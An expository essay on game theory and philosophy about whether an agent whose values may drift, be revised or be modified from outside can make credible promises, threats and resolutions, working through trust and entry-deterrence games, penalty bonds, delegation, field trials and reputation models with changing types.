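# Credible commitment and stable identity: can an agent whose values change bind itself?

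## What a commitment is, and how changing values threaten it

A commitment is anything an agent does now to settle what it will do later. For example, a borrower signs for a loan, a government announces that it will defend an ally, or a smoker decides on Sunday to quit on Monday. Economists, political scientists and moral philosophers have studied such acts, largely because so much cooperation and coercion depends on what one side will do after the other has moved. By the time the agent has to act, keeping the commitment may no longer suit it.

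Much of this work assumes that the agent's values stay the same. Its circumstances may change and temptations may arise, but when it has to act, it still wants what it wanted when it committed. But real agents' values can change. People convert, mellow, or stop caring about a cause they once gave money to. Companies change owners, and developers retrain software. This makes it harder to explain what could give anyone, the agent included, good reason to expect an agent to follow through when it may by then care about different things.

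### Promises, threats and resolutions

A promise is a commitment to another party to do something that party wants. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a bargain requires a promise "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go. Both would gain if she could guarantee her silence, but they may find no way for her to do so, because once free she has every reason to talk.

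A threat is a conditional commitment to do something another party does not want, made to influence that party. Some announcements sound like threats but are only forecasts, as when a shop says it will match a rival's price cut because matching is profitable. Schelling was interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it, such as a threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener does have an incentive to bind himself, because making the threat gets him what he wants and carrying it out gains him nothing.

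If a threat gets the other party to do what the agent wants, the agent never has to carry it out, whereas a promise that succeeds in this way must always be kept. The person who receives a promise can also release the agent from it, but a threat would be useless if its target could do the same.

A resolution is a commitment an agent makes to itself to withstand temptation or doubt that it expects. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, by the philosopher Richard Holton, he describes a resolution as a "contrary inclination defeating intention". He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat, so a reasonable revision doesn't count as weakness of will.

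A commitment is credible if a well-informed observer has good reason to expect follow-through. It is binding if it has force at the time of action, whether by removing options, changing their consequences, creating an obligation or shaping what the agent is willing to do. A commitment can have either property without the other, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's case of the Profligate Pal, who has made and broken so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep the next one. Yet it would be odd if his bad record excused him from keeping it, so his promise is morally binding but not credible. Conversely, if someone promises to go on eating breakfast, everyone can expect her to do it, but not because she promised.

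Being credible also differs slightly from being believed. Schelling remarked that tying one's own hands needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand the constraint. Much therefore depends on transparency, the degree to which others can see an agent's real values, dispositions or decision rule.

### What can change before the time to act

An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, as opposed to its beliefs about how to get them. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, such as a tendency to keep one's word. A practical identity is a description, such as doctor, believer or father, under which an agent values itself and finds some actions required and others unthinkable. Identity stability is the degree to which all three last.

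Value drift is change in values that the agent did not choose. For example, a woman who pledges at twenty to give a tenth of her income to a political movement may find at fifty that she no longer cares about it, though nobody argued her out of it. Deliberate revision is change that the agent brings about on purpose, as when a man enters a monastery hoping to want less. Outside modification is change that someone else makes, for instance by indoctrinating a person or retraining a computer program. It can happen much faster in software than in people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, contrasts the limited pace of biological and cultural adaptation with the ease of changing artificial agents, whose parameters training can update efficiently and whose components others can rewrite almost at will.

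These kinds of change pose different risks to an observer relying on the commitment. Drift has no motive, so although it may remove the values behind a promise, it isn't timed for when breaking the promise would benefit the agent most. Deliberate revision can be, since the agent may revise its values *because* the commitment has become inconvenient. With outside modification, the observer must also consider someone else's motives, and the agent's sincerity is little evidence of those.

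Plain reconsideration changes an agent's plans but not its values, as when a promisor learns that the bridge is out and stays at home. A rough test is whether the agent's earlier values would have recommended the same change had it known then what it knows now. If so, the agent has only reconsidered. The test needs some care because news can also alter values directly. For example, a man might read about a terrorist attack and notice a month later that he no longer cares what happens to foreigners. He learned something, but nothing he learned made a stranger's life matter less by his earlier values, so this is value drift caused by information.

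New information and changed values call for different remedies. Parties can write foreseeable news into the terms of a promise ("unless the bridge is out"), and a promisor whose values haven't changed will interpret those terms as she meant them when she agreed. A promisor whose values have changed may not care what the terms were meant to do, and will look for loopholes in them.

### The trust game

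Promises face a problem even when values never change. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A small game shows exactly where the assurance fails. The first player decides whether to help the promisor, who has promised to repay him. If he helps, she then decides whether to repay.

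| What happens | First player | Promisor |
|---|---|---|
| He does not help | 0 | 0 |
| He helps, she repays | 5 | 5 |
| He helps, she does not repay | −5 | 10 |

The game closely resembles one by the economist David Kreps. In Kreps's version, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe it in *Trust Games and Beyond* (2019), when the first player trusts the second, both get 10 if the second honours that trust. If the second abuses it, the first gets −5 and the second gets 15. Following the sociologist James Coleman, they say a situation is one of trust when the first player acts voluntarily, time passes between the two choices, the second player can abuse trust only if the first has shown it, and abuse leaves the first worse off than if he had never trusted. They add that trust should raise the players' total payoff. In the game here, that total is 10 if she repays, 5 if she does not, and 0 if he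 never helps.

Suppose for now that both players have fixed and selfish values. Each wants the highest number in their own column and knows that the other does too. We can solve the game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision, works out what the player will do there, and then moves back to the decision before it. The promisor decides last. If the first player has helped her, she gets 10 by keeping what she has and 5 by repaying, so she does not repay. The first player can predict this, and he declines to help because helping would bring him −5. Both end with 0, although each would have got 5 if he had helped and she had repaid.

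In game theory, a subgame is the part of a game that begins at a given decision. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if, in every subgame, each player is doing the best he or she can given what the other does, even in subgames the players never reach. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, stress that this assumes players correctly anticipate, at each earlier stage, their own later behaviour as well as everyone else's. So when the promisor makes her promise, both players know that she would break it, and the promise changes none of the payoffs. She would be better off if she were unable to keep the money.

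### The threat game

The second player can make a threat instead. For example, an incumbent firm that has a market to itself might warn a possible entrant that it will start a price war if the entrant comes in.

| What happens | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| It enters, the incumbent accommodates | 4 | 4 |
| It enters, the incumbent fights | −2 | −1 |

We can again reason backward from the last move. After entry, the incumbent gets 4 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it would accommodate, and its threat to fight is empty. The entrant foresees this and enters, since entering gives it 4 and staying out gives it 0.

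Unlike in the trust game, an empty commitment here can be part of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no player can gain by changing his own while the others keep theirs. "Stay out" and "fight if they enter" form one. Given the threat, the entrant does best to stay out, and given that the entrant stays out, the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight. But the incumbent would not fight if the entrant did enter, and one has to examine the subgame that follows entry to see this. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 prize in economics, credited Reinhard Selten with excluding equilibria of this sort, in which threats or promises are often empty because carrying them out is not in the player's interest. The trust game requires no such refinement. A promisor whose promise works has to act on it straight away, and a selfish one would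 rather not, so help followed by repayment is not even a Nash equilibrium.

Entry can be worthwhile even if the entrant is unsure that the incumbent will back down. If the chance of a fight is *q*, the expected payoff from entry is 4(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 4 − 6*q*. Staying out yields 0, so it is the better choice only when *q* is above two thirds. A threat that the incumbent would carry out half the time does not deter entry, because the entrant would gain 4 if the incumbent backed down and lose only 2 in a fight.

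Both answers assume that nothing else holds the second player to her word. The two games belong to non-cooperative game theory, which Mäler described as dealing with situations in which the parties cannot make binding agreements. A large enough penalty for breaking her word would reverse either result. Both answers also assume that the players are selfish, and the evidence is against this. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that laboratory subjects are far more trusting and more trustworthy than selfish players would be, though not all of what looks like trustworthiness is a response to trust. In one experiment they describe, by James Cox, people in the second player's position sent back $4.94 on average after a first player had chosen to trust them. They still gave $2.06 when the same sort of division had come about without any act of trust. General generosity could account for the smaller sum,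 but the difference suggests that some people do care about repaying trust itself.

### How long a promise lasts when values may change

Suppose the promisor is one of those people. She keeps her word as long as her present values last, but if she loses them she behaves like the selfish promisor and keeps the 10. The first player has to help now, and repayment is due later. If the chance that her values last until then is *s*, his expected gain from helping is 5*s* − 5(1 − *s*) = 10*s* − 5, which is positive only if *s* is above one half.

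The hazard of change, *h*, is the chance per period that she loses the values that support the commitment. If *h* stays constant, her values survive *t* periods with chance (1 − *h*)^*t*. With *h* = 0.1, the chance is 0.90 after one period, 0.73 after three, 0.53 after six and 0.48 after seven. The first player can rely on her promise for six periods but should refuse to wait seven, even though she is as sincere about the seventh period as about the sixth. Halving the hazard to 0.05 raises the limit to thirteen periods, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the limit to three.

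Threats stop working sooner in these examples. If the incumbent has a taste for revenge strong enough to make it fight, and that taste has the same 0.1 chance of disappearing each period, the chance that it would still fight is 0.73 after three periods and 0.66 after four. Deterrence requires a chance above two thirds, so the threat protects the market for three periods.

The arithmetic assumes that a changed promisor never repays, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose she would still repay with chance 0.3 after losing her present values, perhaps out of habit or because somebody is watching. The overall chance of repayment is then 0.52 after eleven periods and just under one half after twelve, so the promise is credible for at most eleven periods. If her chance of repaying after the change were above one half, a promise of any length would be credible. In this model, the promisor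 can make a longer promise credible by making her values last or by making repayment depend less on them.

The break-even chance of one half also assumes that the first player cares only about his expected payoff. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, in an experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, asked people for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would give up a safe $10 for a gamble on $15 or $8. Someone who cared only about expected money would answer two sevenths. People asked for a higher chance when the outcome depended on another person's decision to honour or betray them than when it depended on a lottery. A first player who minds betrayal in this way might want a chance of 0.6 in the present game, and he would then rely on the promise for only four periods. A first player who is fond of the promisor might help at a chance well below one half, so six periods is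 only a benchmark.

### Why changeability cuts both ways

The promise in the first game failed because the promisor's selfish values were fixed. With *h* equal to zero, the first player could predict that she would keep the money. If she could come to care about repaying, and he could see that she had, he would help and she would end with 5 instead of 0. Akdeniz and van Veelen make the corresponding point about evolution. Acting unselfishly lowers an individual's payoff, but being committed to acting unselfishly can raise it by changing what others do. They suggest that the second player can commit by *preferring* to send money back and feeling bad about not doing so. An agent that can change its values may therefore be able to commit in the trust game when an agent with fixed selfish values cannot.

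The same ability makes her promise doubtful. She gains 5 from having the new values when he decides, and another 5 from being rid of them once he has helped. If she took them on for the first gain, it is hard to see why she would not drop them for the second. Akdeniz and van Veelen grant that sceptics about the possibility of such commitments have a valid point, and that someone who only seems committed could do better than someone who is, where others cannot reliably tell them apart. They set the difficulty aside and point to experiments in which people return money and reject unfair offers at a cost to themselves. These experiments are fair evidence that many people have such preferences, but they don't show whether someone could acquire them for the occasion and keep them afterwards. A first player who thinks the promisor can change back whenever she likes should put *h*, for the period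 just after he helps, much closer to 1 than to 0.1. With *h* that high, he should not accept even a promise to repay in the next period.

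## Penalties, contracts and removed options

A promisor whose values nobody can rely on may still be able to force herself to repay, or make not repaying hurt her. Two economists analyzed such arrangements in the mid-1950s. Schelling wrote about bargainers who bind themselves in order to influence someone else, and Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, wrote about people who bind themselves because they expect to want the wrong thing later.

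In Schelling's main example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't go higher is useless if the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. The buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself, because a seller who knows about the bet can only take the $16,000 or keep the house.

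Strotz's consumer can abandon a plan without having learned anything new. He gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is, and the weight depends only on how far away it is from the present, not on the calendar date. Suppose he gives full weight to a pleasure now, 0.6 to one next month and 0.5 to one the month after. He can have 10 units of pleasure next month or 15 the month after. Today he prefers to wait for the 15, since 15 × 0.5 is 7.5 and 10 × 0.6 is 6. When next month arrives, he can have 10 immediately or 15 a month later, which he now values at 15 × 0.6 = 9, so he takes the 10. Strotz showed that such a consumer is sure to stick to his plans only if he discounts at a constant rate, with each further month cutting the weight by the same proportion.

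Someone who knows that his preferences will shift can either plan only what he will actually do or "precommit", by ruling options out or setting a penalty for his later self. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned by being paid sooner. Unlike people whose values drift, his planner can predict exactly how his preferences will shift. A woman of twenty who fears that she will care about different things at fifty doesn't know which things, so she can't tell what her later self would mind losing.

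### Three devices and what they survive

The simplest device removes an option. Schelling mentioned trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or the lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening such a driver, and a driver who had come to sympathise with robbers could not help them either. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless, and after that neither has to worry about who governs the other. Removal still binds the agent after value drift, deliberate revision or outside modification, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But it works better for commitments to refrain from something than for commitments to do something well. A surgeon can't remove the option of operating carelessly, for example, though she can make it impossible for herself to leave the hospital.

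A penalty leaves the option open but makes it worse, so it binds only an agent who minds the penalty. In the trust game, the promisor gains 5 by not repaying. If she posts a bond of more than 5 that she loses unless she repays, she will repay even if she is purely selfish. But suppose she owes a week's work on the first player's farm, the bond is in cash, and after posting it she comes to care only a quarter as much about money. Skipping the work is still worth 5 to her, but each unit of cash she forfeits now matters a quarter as much, so the bond must be above 20. In general, if she cares *w* times as much about money as she used to, the bond must exceed 5/*w*. No cash bond will bind someone who has stopped caring about money, and someone who has come to see wealth as a burden might be glad to lose it.

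The bond has to grow only because the penalty is in cash and the debt is not. If she owed cash too, her gain from cheating would shrink along with the penalty, and a bond just above 5 would still be enough. A promisor who expects her values to change but can't say how should therefore post her bond in whatever she would gain by cheating.

The bond also does not have to bind every later self she might become. Suppose the first player thinks that if she loses her present values, there is a 0.6 chance that she will still care about money as she does now. A bond of 6 then keeps the chance of repayment at 0.6 or more however long he waits, which is enough, because he needs only a little over one half.

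If he receives the forfeited bond, any bond above 5 covers his loss when she defaults, so he can help her without knowing anything about her future values. But if the bond is above 10, he would rather she defaulted. With a bond of 20, he would end with 15 if she defaulted and 5 if she repaid, which gives him a reason to stop her from repaying, for example by locking the farm gate on the morning she comes to work.

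The third device is to hand the decision to someone else, and Schelling described two versions of it. A bargainer can send a messenger with fixed instructions and make sure nobody can reach him before the deadline. Or he can bring in a delegate with his own reasons to stand firm, as when an insurance company takes over a motorist's dispute. The motorist might prefer to settle, but the company has to think of its reputation in later cases. Either way, a change in the bargainer's values makes no difference as long as he can't recall the messenger or delegate.

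The outcome now depends on the delegate's values, which can also change. Strotz began his article with Odysseus's orders to his crew to tie him up and, if he begged for release, to "tighten and add to my bonds". The crew could carry out the orders because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song that changed what he wanted. A good delegate is therefore someone the expected cause of change will not affect. Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who expects to lose his youthful ideals, relies on his wife as such a delegate.

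### Keeping the device in place

Schelling himself pointed out a flaw in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so he does better to accept. The promisor in the trust game could do much the same. If a stranger holds her bond of 6, she can offer him 1 to tear up the agreement and remind him that otherwise she will repay and he will get nothing. That would leave her 4 better off than repaying. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that it costs too much to bring them all into the negotiation, or using a third party who is expensive to reach. He also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and would depend for their success on a reputation for never renegotiating.

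A promise can be better protected than a threat, because the person who receives it wants it kept. If the promisor needs the first player's consent to get out of the bond, paying off the stranger who holds it is not enough. A threat lacks this protection because its target doesn't want it carried out. Suppose the incumbent in the threat game has posted a bond that it loses unless it fights, and the entrant comes in anyway. Avoiding a price war is worth 5 to the incumbent and 6 to the entrant, so together they could pay the bondholder up to 11 to release the bond. Schelling noted that after a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing it. He advised anyone making a threat to keep as little discretion as possible, since the other side will count on any loophole it can see.

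### Whether the other side has to see it clearly

Schelling's tactics also require the other side to know about the device. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that if the other side's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable, the advantage of moving first disappears. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, adapted his game, and their version shows why. A leader chooses to be tough or mild, and a follower then yields or resists. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

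| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is mild | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, she yields to a tough leader and resists a mild one, so the leader chooses to be tough and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. Now suppose she receives a false report of his choice one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he will be tough, she must treat any report of mildness as an error, so she yields whatever the report. But then he can get 6.40 by being mild, so she was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where he is mild and she resists, which is the same outcome as if he had not moved first.

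Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the game above, the leader is tough 99 times in a hundred. A report of mildness is then as likely to be true as false, and the follower yields to it about half the time. The leader earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as he would if the follower saw his move perfectly. Even if ten reports in a hundred were false, he would earn 4.60. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with any number of players, slight noise leaves at least one of the original subgame perfect outcomes nearly intact, except when the payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

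Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being sure what the leader will do, which is rare. If she thinks that more than one leader in a hundred is mild for his own reasons, she should believe a report of mildness, and then the other leaders do better by being tough.

Huck and Müller had students play the game for money over five rounds, with a new partner each time. When one report in a hundred was false, 13 of the 20 leaders were tough in the first round and 19 in the last. With ten in a hundred, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a further session of ten rounds it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers mostly believed the reports, and resisted after only 16 of 212 reports of toughness. So noise did little lasting harm to commitment once people had practice. But the first rounds with more noise look much closer to Bagwell's prediction, and people make many important commitments only once.

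### Two trials in the Philippines

Two randomised trials at the same rural bank offered devices like these to ordinary customers, one removing an option and the other setting a penalty. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had the bank offer 710 clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount the client had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added feature, but 202 clients (28.4 percent) still opened one. After a year, average savings among all clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to a control group. That increase was 81 percent of what clients had held before.

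The account did not bind clients completely. They did not have to deposit anything after opening it, and a client saving towards a target amount could have borrowed the missing sum for five minutes and withdrawn everything. The researchers found no sign that anyone did this.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in which smokers could volunteer for a financial penalty if they failed to quit. They deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave the rest to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11 percent signed up, staking an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds of those who signed up failed to quit.

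For most of the smokers who signed, then, the penalty was too weak. Those who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits, which suggests a flaw in the design. The bond grew only if the smoker kept paying into it, so the person it was supposed to restrain also decided its size. The two trials don't show that removing options works better than penalties, since giving up nicotine is harder than leaving savings alone.

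The contract did help some smokers, even after the penalty had ended. In surprise tests at twelve months, when nobody had any money at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that a temporary commitment can help people form good habits. If so, the six-month contract also changed what these smokers were disposed to do after it ended. But both trials dealt with temptations that people could foresee, much like those of Strotz's planner. Neither shows how such a device would work on someone who no longer wanted to save or to quit.

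### When the later self knows better

Strotz sought to explain why people don't bind themselves more often. He argued that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will pay to keep options open for the same reason that they sometimes pay to close them. A device that binds every later self also binds one who has learned something. If Odysseus had seen a reef that his crew had missed and shouted to warn them, they would have tied him tighter.

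Exceptions help a little. The savings account allowed early withdrawal for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and the client had to bring a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. These exceptions are fairly safe because a bank clerk can check the papers. But some clients were saving to start a business, and a client who realised that hers would lose money would have no such document to show. If the bank released everyone who said she had reconsidered her goal, it would also release everyone who just wanted to spend the money.

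Strotz doubted that there was a general answer to which self should prevail. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate, dies within the year and leaves the next in charge, and he asked whose wishes should count when the maker of an irrevocable trust tries to revoke it. He tentatively proposed letting people bind themselves only from a couple of years ahead, when no immediate pleasure is distorting their judgement. That is sensible protection against impatience, but it does much less for the woman who, at twenty, ties up her money until she is fifty. Even with no immediate pleasure tempting her, she may be wrong about what is worth paying for, and by the time she finds out, she will be unable to get at the money.

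## Reputation when the agent behind it may change

Reputation binds an agent more loosely than a locked account does. She can break her word whenever she likes, but she then loses the trust of people she would like to deal with later.

Suppose the promisor plays the trust game repeatedly. First players help her as long as she has always repaid, and after one default nobody helps her again. Repaying brings her 5 every period, while keeping the money brings her 10 once and then nothing. Let δ be the weight she gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Repaying forever is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ). That is at least 10 when δ is one half or more, so a selfish promisor who is patient enough will keep her word without any bond.

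Now suppose there is a probability *h* each period that she stops caring about the income from these dealings, and she gives no weight to anything that happens after that. The weight she gives to the next period falls from δ to δ(1 − *h*). With δ = 0.55, she repays if *h* = 0, but if *h* = 0.1 the weight is 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, just under one half, and she keeps the money. The first player foresees this and does not help, although he would have accepted a 0.9 chance that her values last. The promise fails because she has too little reason to protect a reputation she may soon stop caring about.

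If she cared even a tenth as much about her changed self's income as about her own, and expected that self to go on repaying, she would repay after all. The calculation assumes that no one can affect the hazard. In the model in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends, and fear that it will end can remove the usual incentive to build a reputation.

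Repetition makes trust possible but not certain, since it is also an equilibrium for one side never to help and the other never to repay. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that a good record in such a game isn't evidence of anything. The game after a hundred repayments is the same as it was before the first. People do treat records as evidence, because they are unsure what the other person is like.

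### Imitating a committed type

In 1982 Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, added this uncertainty to the theory. In their models an agent may be a committed type, which always acts in a certain way, or an ordinary type, which does whatever benefits it most.

Suppose the incumbent in the threat game faces twenty possible entrants, one after another, each of whom sees what happened before. If they all know that the incumbent is ordinary, meaning not committed to fighting, backward induction from the twentieth entrant makes every threat to fight not credible. But if they think there is a 2 percent chance that it is committed, even an ordinary incumbent has reason to fight early so as to appear committed, because it loses 5 by fighting an entrant and gains 6 whenever a later one stays out. The first eleven entrants expect this and stay out.

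With *n* entrants left, the next one stays out if the chance of a committed type is above (2/3)^*n*. For the last entrant, this threshold is two thirds. For the one before, it is only four ninths, because an ordinary incumbent will sometimes fight too, just often enough to bring the total chance of a fight up to two thirds. The threshold is 0.017 with ten entrants left and 0.026 with nine, so the twelfth entrant comes in. Eric Rasmusen makes a similar point in his lecture notes, *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993), about players who pretend that they can only reciprocate. The other side doesn't care whether they are pretending, as long as they keep it up.

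Drew Fudenberg and David Levine turned the idea into a general bound. Let *v*\* be the most an agent could get by publicly committing to an action, and let μ be the probability observers initially assign to her being a type that always takes that action. For any positive μ and η, there is a δ̄ below 1 such that an ordinary agent whose discount factor δ is above δ̄ gets an average payoff of at least *v*\* − η in every equilibrium. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), they extended this to observers who see only noisy signals of the agent's actions.

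Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the bound with a firm that chooses how hard to work while a new customer each period chooses what to order. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever customers order, low effort earns the firm 1 more than high effort, but if it could commit to high effort it would get 2 instead of 1. Suppose customers can see past effort and think there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is committed. A customer who orders the standard product must think high effort no more likely than low. If the firm then works hard, later customers will think it at least twice as likely to be committed. Six doublings raise the chance from 1 percent to 64 percent, and from then on customers order the customised product. So a firm that always works hard receives at most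 six standard orders, which barely lower the average payoff of a patient firm. That average is at least 2 − 2(1 − δ) log₂(1/μ), where μ is the initial chance that the firm is committed and δ is its discount factor. With μ at 0.01 and δ at 0.99, this is 1.87.

The bound doesn't help in the trust game. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a game with the same payoffs, divided by five, in which a customer decides whether to buy before the firm decides how hard to work. If nobody buys, nobody finds out how the firm would have behaved, so the firm can't change customers' expectations. It may earn nothing forever, even though customers think it could be committed. A promisor therefore needs somebody to trust her before she has earned it, perhaps a first player who is fond of her. Threats don't have this problem, because an incumbent that can't demonstrate its toughness when nobody enters is already getting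 its 10.

One might also doubt that anyone is so committed that she gains nothing from cheating, and Pei (2020) doesn't assume that anyone is. In his model, every type of seller gains from betraying buyers, but the buyers don't know how much she gains. The highest payoff a patient seller can get then depends on only one feature of the buyers' beliefs, the smallest gain they think possible.

### Why an unchanging agent loses its reputation

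Fudenberg and Levine's bound concerns the agent's payoff as calculated at the start. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) asked what happens to the reputation later. They assumed that customers see only a noisy sign of effort, such as whether the product works. Any sign can follow any level of effort, but over many periods the frequency of each sign would reveal which level the firm was choosing. They also assumed an ordinary firm would rather not work hard once customers expect it to. Under these conditions, if the firm is ordinary and its type never changes, then with probability one customers eventually learn that it is ordinary.

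The argument is by contradiction. If customers stayed unsure forever whether the firm was committed, the signs they see would have to look like those a committed firm produces, or they would have learned the difference. So they must expect even an ordinary firm to work hard, and they order the customised product whatever the latest sign was. But an ordinary firm that realises this has nothing to lose by slacking, so it slacks, which contradicts the customers' expectation that it would work hard.

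The reputation usually wears away through small lapses. Once customers have nearly made up their minds about the firm, one faulty product hardly changes their opinion, so each lapse does the firm almost no harm, but together the lapses reveal what kind of firm it is. If customers could see effort perfectly, a single lapse would reveal this, and fear of exposure could keep the firm working hard indefinitely.

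A very patient firm still does well, because it earns so much before customers learn that it is ordinary. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the product fails a third of the time even when the firm works hard. A firm that everyone knew to be ordinary would earn 1 per period. A sufficiently patient ordinary firm with a reputation expects to average at least 1.75 per period, although in some equilibria it almost certainly ends up slacking permanently.

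### How hidden change renews a reputation

Cripps and colleagues suggested that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing observers' uncertainty. Changes in the agent can do this, as long as nobody sees them happen.

Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Christopher Phelan in which customers see effort perfectly, but in each period a new owner, who may be committed or ordinary, secretly takes over the firm with probability *h*. Permanent distrust no longer works as a punishment. If ordinary owners slacked for ever after a lapse, one period of hard work would convince customers that a committed owner had arrived. They would forgive the firm at once, and it could cheat them again. The same problem undermines the repeated trust game, where the promisor repaid only because nobody would ever forgive her if she didn't.

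Reputation can instead move in a cycle. Say *h* is 0.1 and half of new owners are committed. After a lapse, customers know that the owner was ordinary, so the chance that the current owner is committed is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the firm keeps working hard, that chance rises to 0.14, then 0.30, then 0.59. Once it is above one half, an ordinary owner slacks, and the climb starts again. The equilibrium exists only if δ(1 − *h*) is above one half. This is nearly the same condition as in the trust game, so an owner with δ = 0.55 would again fall just short.

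Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, proved a more general result that also covers noisy signals. However bad the firm's record, customers can't rule out that a committed owner has just taken over. If μ is the chance that a new owner is committed, they must put the probability that this has happened at *h*μ or more. An ordinary owner who starts working hard will surprise them, and each surprise raises their estimate of the chance that the owner is committed. If he is patient enough, he gains more from their renewed trust than he loses while earning it. Because their estimate never falls below *h*μ, he can do this after any history, so the reputation never disappears for good.

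The hazard also does harm, since customers must always allow for the chance that a good owner has just left. Both effects appear in the sum

(1 − δ) log(1/(*h*μ)) + log(1/(1 − *h*)).

The part with (1 − δ) is the owner's loss from having to win customers back from the lowest estimate, and the rest is the loss from their continuing doubt. The payoff that the owner can count on after any history approaches *v*\* as the sum approaches zero. So *h* must approach zero as δ approaches 1, but slowly enough that (1 − δ) log(1/*h*) also approaches zero. For example, *h* can shrink in proportion to 1 − δ or any fixed positive power of it.

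Suppose that, for the firm in the table with visible effort, a tenth of new owners are committed, and an owner weights the next period by 0.99 times the chance that he is still in charge. With *h* = 0.05, the formula guarantees him only 0.94, less than the 1 he could get with no reputation. The guarantee is 1.57 when *h* is 0.01 and 1.71 when it is 0.001, but it drops to 1.53 when *h* is one in a million. With no hazard there is no guarantee after a lapse, because customers who have caught him once will always know that he is not committed. These figures are lower limits, not forecasts, so the best hazard may be somewhat different, but a hazard can clearly be too low as well as too high. How low it can go depends on how often the parties deal with each other. *Maintaining a permanent reputation with replacements* shows that even extremely rare replacements are enough to sustain a reputation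 if the parties deal often enough.

Wiseman (2006), in *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, found that an incumbent who switches at random between a tough type and a weak one can't sustain any reputation for toughness if the types don't last long enough. The threat game shows why: even an entrant who was certain that the incumbent was tough last period would enter if the chance that it had since become weak was above one third.

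### Showing that one is not a bad type

An agent may care more about not seeming incompetent than about seeming virtuous. This idea gave Mailath and Samuelson (1998) their title, *Your reputation is who you're not, not who you'd like to be*. In their 2001 model, no firm is committed to high effort. Customers fear that the firm is inept and capable only of low effort, and they pay more when they are surer that it is competent.

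Suppose a product works with probability 0.8 after high effort and 0.2 after low effort. If the owner never changes, a competent firm that works hard eventually convinces nearly everyone that it is competent. Once customers are 99.9 percent sure, a faulty product lowers their confidence only to 99.6 percent, so effort is no longer worth its cost. Now let *h* be 0.1, with half of new owners inept. No run of good products can raise customers' confidence above about 93 percent, and from there one faulty product lowers it to 75 percent. If effort is cheap enough, a competent firm then has reason to work hard in every period. The model assumes that customers respond only to their beliefs about the firm's competence and don't join together to punish it.

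Hidden change thus helps here because it keeps customers from taking a trusted firm for granted, whereas in the work of Ekmekci and colleagues it helps because it lets a disgraced firm rebuild its reputation.

### Which changes a reputation tolerates

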